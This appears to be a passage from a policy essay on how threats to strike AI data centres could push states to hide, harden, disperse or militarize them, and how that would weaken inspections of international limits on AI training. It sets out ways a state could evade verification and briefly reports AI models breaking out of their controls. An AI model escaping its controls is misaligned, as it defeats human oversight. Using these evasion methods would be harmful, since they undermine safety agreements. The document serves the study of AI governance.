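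Mao could not have made his factories safe by joining an agreement. The case shows that fear of attack can make a government militarize and hide its industry, but not that a government would do so if it could gain protection by limiting that industry. Some of the militarization also outlasted the danger. According to Naughton, Zhenhua, the main company to come out of the Guizhou complex, still has military electronics as its core mission.

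### What have the United States and China done since 2025?

The American government has brought AI closer to the armed forces in several ways. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies leases of up to 50 years on land at five bases for AI data centres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The Army followed on 26 March 2026 with conditional agreements for data centres at two sites. The investment firm Carlyle would use about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026).

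These data centres will stand on military land, but the companies will pay for them, build them and run them. The companies can also sell spare computing power commercially, according to KXXV. If the Army's work and a bank's work are done in the same building, the arrangement will mix military and civilian computing, which the law of armed conflict encourages governments to avoid.

The Pentagon is also doing more AI work in secret. On 9 January 2026, in a memo with a classified annex, the defence secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that the memo treats an AI arms race as an established fact. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, after models had broken out of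 their controls.

In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the consumer protection and federal personnel agencies. The force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that it will consult consumers and religious organizations. None of this gives the force command of a company's training runs, although putting an intelligence chief at the head of AI policy looks like a step towards military control.

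Much less is public about China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential work. This is state control over staff, but it is much milder than putting a laboratory under military command. China's military has also controlled parts of the country's electronics industry since the 1960s, so a defence connection today needn't be a response to a recent threat.

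### How much of this did strike threats cause?

The timing suggests that strike threats were not the main cause in the United States. The Air Force's offer and the Pentagon memo both came before Iran hit the first Amazon data centre on 1 March 2026. The Army announced the companies it had chosen less than four weeks after that attack, but it had picked them through a competition and was following a 2025 executive order.

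Officials also gave other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) attributes the Army's plan to the armed forces' growing need for computing power. In *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the U.S. Air Force said it was responding to two executive orders, one on American leadership in AI and the other on faster permits for data centres. Clayton told an interviewer that "the risk of not being first is high", which is a reason to race. These statements don't rule out an unstated worry about missiles, since governments may prefer not to advertise that their data centres are vulnerable. But a government worried mainly about missiles would be unlikely to choose two large sites and publish their acreage.

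Fear of theft explains secrecy about staff and research better than fear of attack does. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton cited the case as a warning about espionage, though he didn't say a foreign government was behind it. Companies would have reason to vet employees and restrict access even if nobody had proposed bombing a data centre.

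Cyber sabotage is harder to separate from theft, because an employee who can copy a model's weights may also be able to damage them. Background checks guard against both, so a check alone doesn't show which danger the employer had in mind. Some of the new secrecy may therefore be a response to the kind of covert sabotage that MAIM recommends, even if the threat of missile strikes contributed little.

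Threats of attack explain air defence much better than they explain military control of AI programmes. After the attacks of 2026, the UAE began considering interceptors, which would do nothing against spies or foreign competitors. Military demand, the race with China and fear of theft are enough to explain nearly everything the US government has done so far. However, no government has publicly threatened to bomb a particular American or Chinese frontier data centre, and a credible threat to do so might have effects that haven't appeared yet.

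In the Gulf, military work also came before some of the threats. Amazon already had its Pentagon contract when the war began, and Iran said it fired on the Bahrain site in July because the company provided services to American military intelligence. A government that brings AI into its armed forces to win a race may create the threat of attack that it later cites as a reason for more military protection.

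## What would concealment and hardening do to inspections of AI training?

Inspectors can still do their work at a data centre guarded by soldiers if the government lets them in. But burial, dispersal and secrecy each interfere with different parts of that work, so how much they hinder it depends on how inspectors would check a limit on training.

The most detailed descriptions of these inspections are in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the American research institute RAND and four colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. Nobody has yet tried the methods in these reports on a real AI agreement, and many of the technical ones still need years of development.

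### How inspectors would check a limit

The process begins with declarations, in which companies and governments report which large clusters they own, where the chips are and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues would exempt small owners and concentrate on clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips. A central registry would record the owner and location of the chips, with a new entry after each sale. Declarations about use are more sensitive because they include a model's weights, training data and code.

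Inspectors would then trace chips from the factory to the data centre. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so inspectors could record new chips there and check random samples until the owners destroyed the chips. This record, called a chain of custody, would give inspectors continuity of knowledge. Ordinary serial numbers wouldn't be enough, because a cheat could copy them. A secret key stored inside each chip would be better proof of its identity, but experts don't know how well existing chips protect their keys from a determined government.

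At each declared site, inspectors would count a sample of the chips, install cameras and monitor the doors used to move equipment in and out. They could also compare the building's power use with what the declared chips should need.

Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. One method is to repeat part of the work. The operator keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on a separate cluster and check whether they get roughly the same result. Both sides have to trust that cluster, so the inspecting side would supply and run the machines while the inspected state controlled what left the room. Inspectors would also need tests for forgery, since an operator might invent a record of a run that never happened.

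Inspectors only have to show that the chips had too little unexplained time for a forbidden run, not repeat every calculation. Both reports call this approach compute accounting. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s, each performing 400 trillion useful calculations per second, and inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of one month. The other 5% of their time is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations, half of what a cap of 10²⁵ would allow. If the same share stays unexplained for a year, the total reaches about 6 × 10²⁵. A developer could also hide work within a declared run. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run honestly declared at 10²⁵ calculations might really take 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could pass off other work as this repetition.

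A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. An operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't exchange results fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think operators could make this change within a year using existing technology, though training methods that communicate less often, such as DiLoCo, might get around it.

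Chips might eventually produce a signed certificate for each job they run. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this, and point out that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 count would cost about $600 billion at the same price. Governments could instead attach devices to existing chips to record the chips' power use or the data they exchange.

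Inspectors also have to look for undeclared compute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to do this without the suspected state's permission, including satellite images, heat and electricity readings, customs records and unusual payments. It also gives a way to evade each one. A state could pump waste heat into a large body of water, put a data centre inside a power plant, pay through shell companies, or use older or home-made chips that leave no customs record.

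The remaining evidence comes from the many people who work on AI models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can point out false statements, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person, so that their government can't easily keep them from talking. Rewarding whistleblowers could also help. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million.

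Baker and colleagues arrange the main methods in six layers:

1. Security features built into the chips
2. Devices that record the data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as power use
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence services

They think each layer could check compliance with a whole agreement on its own if it were fully developed. The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

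A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false statements about declared chips but only 20% of hidden clusters. The government would hide a cluster, and its chance of getting caught would be about 20%, however good the inspections at declared sites were. Concealment by a threatened state therefore damages verification more than that state's share of the world's chips might suggest, because it makes finding hidden clusters, already the hardest part of verification, even harder.

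### A buried site and a secret site

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre under a mountain much as they would one above ground, as the IAEA did at Fordow. They can count the chips, install sensors and interview the staff, and a tunnel with two entrances may be easier to guard against smuggling than a campus with a long fence. Inspectors would need to visit during construction, because a finished tunnel could have side chambers hidden behind a wall.

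However, burying a facility makes inspectors more dependent on the government's cooperation. If a government expels inspectors from a surface campus, satellites can still show whether the cooling equipment is running and lorries are arriving. Satellites show much less of a bunker, so outsiders lose more information if inspectors lose access, as they did at Iran's damaged sites after June 2025.

Undeclared sites are much harder to deal with. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that they were the main weakness of early nuclear inspections. The IAEA originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, although all of those weapons programmes were discovered by others or abandoned before they produced a bomb. After Iraq's programme came to light, governments gave inspectors more information and wider access. Baker knows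 of no major failure under the strongest version of this system, but he couldn't have counted a secret programme that nobody has found.

Inspectors would be more likely to find a second cluster hidden inside a declared data centre, because they could compare the building's total power use with what the declared chips should need.

### Which methods still work?

The table is an original assessment based on the reports' descriptions of how each method works. It assumes the state has signed an agreement and still admits some inspectors.

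| Method | Concealment | Hardening | Dispersal | Militarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registry | Incomplete from the start | Little effect | Many more entries | State may demand exemptions |
| Chain of custody | Works for new chips, misses those already hidden | Little effect | Works if it covers small owners | Works until chips enter a closed base |
| Visits to declared sites | Miss the hidden site | Work, preferably from construction onwards | Work, but need more inspectors | State may restrict them |
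| Checks on what chips compute | Miss the hidden chips | Little effect | Need equipment at many small sites | Difficult if the work is secret |
| Satellite images, heat and power readings | Much weaker | See less of a buried site | Much weaker | Show the site but not its use |
| Customs and financial records | Weaker if the state uses smugglers | May reveal the building work | More purchases to trace | Weaker if budgets are secret |
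| Whistleblowers and interviews | Work if insiders dare to talk | Builders are extra witnesses | More potential witnesses | Weaker because of vetting and secrecy laws |
| National intelligence | Works, with more effort | Little effect | More people and messages to follow | Faces stronger counterespionage |

Concealment damages inspections the most, and hardening damages them the least, provided the state declares the hardened site. If a state conceals a site, inspectors can still track the chain of custody for new chips and gather information from people.

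Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to concentrate on tracking chips, mainly because a state could disperse its training. Instead of training a model on 100,000 H100s in one place, it could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and several hundred data centres worldwide already have room for more than that. Even if dispersal raised the cost by 30%, they think a government determined to cheat could afford it. Inspecting every data centre would also waste much of the inspectors' time, since most have no AI chips.

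Baker and colleagues likewise think that decentralized training would make hidden sites harder to find, but that whistleblowing and the chain of custody could still work. The chain of custody tracks chips wherever they go, so spreading them across many sites makes little difference. Whistleblowing may even work better, because a project with many sites needs more staff.

This works less well if the rules exempt small owners. If nobody had to report fewer than 500 chips, a state could spread 100,000 chips among just over 200 front companies, and none would have to report. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips. That would burden many universities and small companies, which the exemption is meant to spare.

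A threat of attack could also discourage whistleblowers. An engineer might be willing to report a secret cluster if the result would be an inspection and a fine for the employer, but not if it could be a missile strike on colleagues. A government could exploit this fear by telling its staff that informants are choosing targets for the enemy.

AI may reduce the number of witnesses. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems can do more and more of the engineering, so a future project might need far fewer people. People would still have to build and maintain the data centres, but they might not know what the chips were computing.

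### Data centres on military bases

Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because this could make verification much harder. A government may refuse to let foreigners into a building that also runs its classified networks, even if it has nothing to hide about AI. Inspectors could then infer little from a refusal, because a government that was hiding something could give the same reason.

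The American plans for data centres at Fort Bliss and Dugway are milder examples, since companies will run them. Inspectors would still have to cross military land, and the army might object to their cameras and measuring equipment. If American and Chinese developers both moved onto military bases, each government could cite the other's restrictions to justify its own.

Militarization also makes evidence about staff harder to interpret. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to a secret AI project. If a group of them stopped publishing and moved to a remote town, that would be a useful warning, but a much weaker one if hundreds of others had already moved to legitimate classified jobs. A military project can also use only a small, closely watched team, which Baker and colleagues identify as a weakness of relying on people for evidence.

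Some checks might still be possible at a secret site. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors read the code once and record power use and network traffic while the chips do permitted work on harmless data. Later they check only that new readings stay close to the recorded ones. The same model should produce similar readings whether it answers questions about sport or national security, so the army needn't show inspectors its secret data.

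Researchers have identified computing jobs from such readings, but nobody in those studies was trying to deceive them. A state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it more slowly. If training normally used 40% of a chip's capacity and answering questions used 20%, slowing training to 20% would double the time it takes. A government might accept that delay for a project it considered vital. Scher and Thiergart hope that readings from the site itself would make deception harder, because the state would have to imitate a much more precise pattern.

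They also suggest that inspectors who have read the code might live on site for a while, with limited contact with their home country. If AI advances quickly, the inspectors' knowledge of training methods could be out of date within months or a couple of years, but the location of a tunnel entrance would stay useful to an attacker for much longer.

### Does a declaration give an attacker a list of targets?

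A rival with a complete registry would know where every large cluster was and how many chips it held, so its military planners could rank the sites by importance. Inspectors could also report each building's layout, where its backup generators are and how heat leaves the building.

A registry of AI sites would tell a rival little about a large campus that satellites don't already show, but it would reveal much more about a dispersed project. A rival that might have spent years looking for 50 sites would get all 50 addresses at once. A state that disperses its sites therefore has more reason to keep them secret than a state with a single visible campus.

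Baker acknowledges that data centre locations could be sensitive but thinks states can manage the risk of disclosing them, because they accepted similar or greater risks in nuclear treaties. Nearly every country agreed to disclose its nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In the later report, Baker and colleagues repeat the comparison and add that deterrence and shielding, a form of hardening, could reduce the danger of an attack.

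These precedents show that fear of an attack needn't prevent disclosure, even between enemies. But the Americans and Soviets could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, and satellites could already photograph many of the bases. Most of the countries that declared nuclear power stations had no particular reason to expect an attack on them. Neither precedent involves a state that cannot retaliate and faces an open threat to the facilities it is declaring. Iran was much closer to that position, and it later accused the IAEA of leaking information to its attackers.

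The comparison is therefore most encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, and less so for a country such as the UAE. Baker also notes that governments now treat AI security as a fairly low priority, so they may accept less intrusion than they did for nuclear weapons. He expects this difference to shrink if the dangers of AI become more pressing.

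An international inspectorate might keep the list safer than a rival government would, but it would probably still need tips from that government's intelligence agencies, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. The same agencies might also be choosing targets to attack, and UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows how hard it can be to keep inspection separate from targeting.

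Chips might be able to show roughly where they are without revealing an address. A server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre takes about one millisecond to travel 100 km and back, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 km away. Using several servers could narrow the location to a region. This would help a state prove that its chips were still in the country, but somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure version is at least two years away.

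Monitoring devices also create a risk of cyber sabotage, because a device attached to thousands of chips could contain a hidden function that spies on or damages them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and keep all the devices off the internet so nobody can send them all a command at once.

Some proposals would give inspectors direct power over the chips. Chips could stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, or sit in a case that destroyed them if anyone opened it. A rival that gained control of the licences could disable a country's AI industry without attacking it physically. To prevent this, an agreement could require several parties to approve a shutdown, or let the state issue its own licences while inspectors watched. A government that feared sabotage might still prefer to hide some chips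 before anyone attached a device to them.

### Why it matters when the count begins

Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but they have no tracking records for chips already sold. For those, they would have to start with owners' reports and check them against manufacturers' sales records, inspections and intelligence. If a state hid some chips before a chip registry opened and explained their absence with false papers, later inspections of the declared chips might all be accurate and still not reveal the hidden ones.

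Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips early. They estimated that the number of high-performance AI chips in the world was in the low millions when they wrote, so the 2026 count of 20.2 million would mean several times as many to trace. Preparing to attach secure devices to existing chips could take one to three years, and a state could hide some of the chips in that time. New chips with better built-in security would take two to five years to develop and become a large share of the total, and neither measure would cover chips that inspectors couldn't find.

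The gap can be compared with a frontier training run. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, but outside estimates for GPT-4 in 2023 were about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the largest runs have grown fourfold each year since then, a run in autumn 2026 would need about 2.6 × 10²⁷. The table treats every missing chip as an H100 performing 400 trillion useful calculations per second, and assumes the owner can use them all together without losing efficiency.

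| Share of 20.2 million chips missing | Number of chips | Approximate power | Sites of 5,000 chips | Time to complete a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 202,000 | 260 MW | about 40 | about 12 months |
| 5% | 1.01 million | 1,300 MW | about 200 | about 10 weeks |

A count that was 99% complete could still miss enough chips to train a frontier model in about a year. If dispersal made training 30% slower, the run would take nearly 16 months. If the count missed 5% of chips, a state would have more uncounted chips than most frontier projects are likely to use, and could repeat the run several times a year.

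These figures are rough, because the true size of a current frontier run could be several times higher or lower, and newer chips do more work than an H100. The missing chips also needn't all belong to one owner. China, for example, owned so little of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 that it could hardly account for a 5% gap without smuggled chips. Some of the missing chips would be broken, or in use at companies with poor records.

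Still, gaps of 5% and 1% are both plausible. The roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to stay untraced are almost exactly 5% of their total, though inspectors with access to company records should trace more. A 1% gap is within the AI Futures Project's range for what China alone could hide.

As factories made more chips, a fixed number of hidden chips would become a smaller share of the total, but the danger from them wouldn't fall as fast. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the owner of the 202,000 chips in the 1% gap waited a year, the chips could produce a model as capable as today's frontier in about four months. After two years, it would take about six weeks. An agreement that also slowed research into algorithms would give inspectors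 longer to find the hidden chips.

Inspectors would probably see a gap like this only as a difference between two sets of records, and at first have no way to tell whether the cause was a secret cluster or careless bookkeeping. Baker and colleagues propose asking for an explanation, investigating further and demanding more access before temporarily shutting down some clusters or imposing a partial penalty. This approach depends on the suspected state continuing to cooperate. An honest government that can't find its missing chips may be afraid to admit it if its rival has threatened to bomb violators.

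## Can threatened states be given reasons to stay open?

A government that has lost track of some chips is more likely to admit it if it is confident that the admission won't get its data centres bombed. States could build that confidence by becoming resilient enough that they no longer need to threaten each other's AI projects. They could also promise not to attack sites that the other side declares, or write limits on the use of force into the agreement that restricts AI.

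Such measures help monitoring mainly if they make a rival more likely to find a hidden site or less likely to strike a compliant one, which are both risks in the worked example above. The states concerned also have to believe that the measures have this effect.

### Preparing to survive a rival's lead

Many people expect the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the concern that this belief could drive countries to war. It advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War idea of "riding out" a nuclear attack, which meant absorbing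 it with enough weapons left to retaliate. A government that could do that didn't have to fire at the first warning.

In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could about foreign AI programmes, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. His plan centres on resilience, from better cybersecurity to training the public for disasters. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

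Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He says nuclear peace lasted because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to keep threatening a first strike. He also doubts that leaders will face the desperate choice that MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single advance would put one country in control of the rest.

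The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a nuclear-armed state could probably survive even a rival's AGI. The rival could never rehearse an attack to destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons at once, and the state could use submarines, mobile launchers, decoys and random movements to disrupt it. Wildeford and Delaney likewise think states could harden their nuclear systems against AI-enabled cyberattacks. If they are right, a state has less to gain from a secret project.

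However, neither RAND proposal limits AI. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy isn't meant to restrict the pace of progress. The strategy gives states one less reason to hide compute, but it doesn't encourage them to limit it. It also does little to address concerns like Yudkowsky's, because being able to survive a rival's lead doesn't help if the rival has lost control of its AI.

Mazarr's plan could even make monitoring worse, because he suggests protecting AI facilities partly by hiding and dispersing them. Yet his essay ends with a ChatGPT summary, which he praises, that criticizes threats for encouraging secrecy. If both countries followed his advice, each would try to learn everything about the other's AI programme while concealing its own.

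A government could adopt the rest of the plan without the concealment, because interceptors, spare power supplies and backup copies of data all work even when a facility's location is known.

### Does hardening a data centre make war less likely?

MAIM depends on frontier AI projects staying vulnerable to attack, as does a treaty that relies on force as a last resort. If a violator trains its models deep enough underground, the other parties may have to choose between sanctions, which work slowly, and a wider war.

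Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, discusses this conflict in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. A state can discourage an attack by making it likely to fail, or reassure its rivals by staying open to punishment, but it can't fully do both. He is sceptical about deliberate vulnerability in the American case because the country's AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Making it vulnerable enough would be physically and politically difficult.

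Cold War strategists had a similar argument about what to protect. Many thought that protecting missiles made war less likely, because it guaranteed that a country could retaliate, which removed the advantage of striking first. They worried more about defending cities, since a country that no longer feared retaliation might be more willing to attack.

People who disagree about hardening data centres mostly disagree about whether it is more like defending cities or protecting an ordinary factory. If superintelligence could make one country dominant, hardening the site where a company trains it is like defending cities, because it helps the owner reach a position where nobody can punish it. If Mazarr is right that progress will be slow and uneven, the data centre is closer to an ordinary factory, and protecting it poses little threat to others.

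A government can get some of the benefit without settling that question if it hardens its nuclear forces, electricity grid and ordinary computing services against a rival's AI but leaves its training clusters above ground. The rival's progress would then be less frightening, but the government's own violation of the limit would still be exposed.

The strength of the protection matters too. Interceptors that stop Iranian drones wouldn't stop a large American missile attack, so the UAE could protect itself from Iran without putting its data centres beyond the reach of a great power. This compromise doesn't work between the United States and China, because any defence that let one resist an unjustified attack by the other would also let it resist enforcement.

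Hardening may also provoke a strike before the builders finish, as Israel's warnings about Fordow suggested. It is expensive, and Mueller points out that a state pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. If a data centre is well defended, an attacker may instead target its power lines, chip supplier or engineers. Companies that don't believe in the danger will resist hardening because it makes them less efficient.

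### Missile silos that satellites could count

A hardened site can still be easy to monitor. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft with a heavy lid, which protects the missile from all but a very close nuclear explosion. But builders can't easily disguise the excavation, the fences and the roads. In 1972, through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite, without inspectors on the ground.

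Missile silos remain hard to hide. In 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 under construction near Yumen in western China. The Chinese government had not announced them, and builders had covered many of the holes.

Satellites can't see inside a closed silo, which is why the 1972 agreement counted launchers instead of missiles. They also can't show what the chips in a buried data centre are doing, so the comparison with silos supports hardening data centres only at declared sites that inspectors can enter.

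Around 1980 the United States planned a system that combined hardening, limited concealment and openness. It would have moved 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners couldn't know which shelters to hit. Openings in the shelter roofs would have let Soviet satellites check from time to time that there were no extra missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981.

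A state could try the same with AI by declaring more data halls than it had chips to fill and letting inspectors count the total. This would probably work badly, because technicians can't keep moving a large cluster between buildings, and the heat and power use would show which halls were occupied.

### India and Pakistan's promise not to attack

In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. The two countries' leaders agreed informally in 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 that came into force in 1991.

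The agreement is about a page long. Each country promises not to take part in or encourage, directly or indirectly, any action meant to destroy or damage a nuclear installation in the other. The promise covers reactors, enrichment plants, fuel factories and other places that hold nuclear material. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude.

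India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every year since 1992. In that time they have fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, massed their armies along the border in 2001 and 2002, and bombed each other's territory in 2019 and May 2025. Neither is known to have attacked a nuclear installation on the other's list. During the fighting in 2025, rumours spread online that India had hit a suspected Pakistani nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. The Indian air force denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no release of radiation in Pakistan.

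That record is impressive for two countries that trust each other so little, but the promise may not explain much of it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material across the region, including over the attacker, so they had good reasons to leave these sites alone even without the promise.

The lists have also done little to open either programme to outsiders. Each government decides what to include, neither publishes its list, and no inspector checks them. After the first exchange, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. The agreement also doesn't limit either programme, and both countries have built many more nuclear weapons since they signed it.

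An AI version would need two changes. The first is to protect only declared sites. The India-Pakistan agreement covers "any" nuclear installation, so a country doesn't formally lose protection for one it leaves off its list. Under the AI version, a hidden data centre would be unprotected, which would give its owner a reason to declare it. The list would also make hidden sites somewhat easier to find, because intelligence agencies could rule out the declared sites and concentrate on other buildings with large substations and unusual cooling equipment.

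The second change is to make protection depend on continued access for inspectors. Otherwise a state could declare an enormous cluster, use it to break the limit and claim that nobody was allowed to attack it.

In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the need for secrecy would defeat an AI version of the IAEA. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because a visit to a power station revealed little about their other military strengths, whereas AI inspections could reveal much more.

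Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. A rival could then tell a military data centre from a commercial one more easily, which should reduce mistaken attacks. But the cartel wouldn't enforce a limit on frontier training, because a company can break that limit as easily as an army can.

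A rival might keep a promise not to attack declared data centres in peacetime, since openly attacking the United States or China would be very dangerous even without the promise. In wartime, the temptation to break it would be greater than it is for India and Pakistan, which have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Bombing a data centre releases no radiation, and a state that uses AI to choose targets or plan operations gives its enemy a strong military reason to attack the computers.

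The wording of India and Pakistan's agreement seems broad enough to cover a cyberattack too, but covert sabotage is hard to trace. Mueller thinks better ways of tracing attacks to their source are desirable under any strategy, and they are close to essential for this remedy.

Nor would a promise between Washington and Beijing, however reliable, protect the UAE from Iran.

### What the treaties of 1972 said about concealment

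The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT agreement on launchers, both signed in 1972, contain nearly identical rules on monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union would each use satellites and other national technical means to check compliance. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring or impede it through deliberate concealment. Neither country had formally accepted such monitoring before.

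The word "deliberate" left room for argument. In the 1970s the United States put shelters over some of its missile silos during upgrades and said the shelters kept out the weather. The Soviet Union complained in the private commission the two countries had set up for such disputes. The Americans made the shelters smaller, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification. The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the episode shows that a specific rule can settle an argument about motives.

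A rule for AI would have to be equally specific about burial. A government that puts a data centre in a mountain can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants protection from bombs. An agreement could avoid having to judge its motives by allowing burial only if the government declares the site before digging and admits inspectors during construction.

The best-known violation of the ABM Treaty also shows how a state can respond to a violation without force. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The United States protested for years and refused to conclude new strategic arms treaties while the radar stood. The Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

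The United States could wait because one unfinished radar didn't threaten its survival. A frontier training run can finish in months, so an AI agreement would need a much faster procedure, which would leave less time to correct a false alarm.

### A draft treaty with force as the last step

MIRI has written a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would coordinate the inspections.

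The draft would make hidden compute easier to find in several ways:

- Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities. Any larger cluster elsewhere would be a violation.
- They couldn't spread their chips over so many sites that inspectors were unable to keep up.
- They would accept the 1972 rules against concealment and interference.
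- They would offer asylum to whistleblowers who revealed concealed chips or undeclared data centres, and to their families.

Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, so the limit on unmonitored clusters leaves some margin. But the limit may be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

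If one member suspects another, the draft sets out a series of responses:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| A member raises a concern | The suspected state acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains itself within five days |
| Challenge inspection | If the Executive Council agrees to one, the state must grant access within 24 hours |
| The Council finds a violation | It can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions |
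| "Protective Actions" | The Council can recommend that members take drastic steps to stop the work |

This procedure gives a compliant state a chance to clear its name before anyone uses force. A state can also use it to complain that another member has misused Protective Actions. Both features should lower the risk of a mistaken attack.

Unlike other countries, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection of their own territory, because the Council acts only by consensus and they are at first its only members. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's governing council votes against it within 12 hours, and the suspected state has no vote.

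The two main rivals may therefore never agree on a finding. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification effort and giving both everything the technical body learns. But if China's evidence convinced it that the United States was cheating, and the United States vetoed an inspection, China would again have to decide alone whether to attack.

The draft allows for that decision. It says self-defence may require pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence, and cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The commentary expresses hope that the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but acknowledges that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary.

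The legal claim is also open to dispute. Mueller's chapter distinguishes pre-emptive war, where a state strikes just before its enemy does, from preventive war, where it strikes to avoid a worse fight later. Pre-emptive war may be legal, but preventive war usually isn't. Bombing an unfinished training run looks more like preventive war, unless the attacker can show that the finished system would cause immediate harm.

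### Who would trust the draft's protections?

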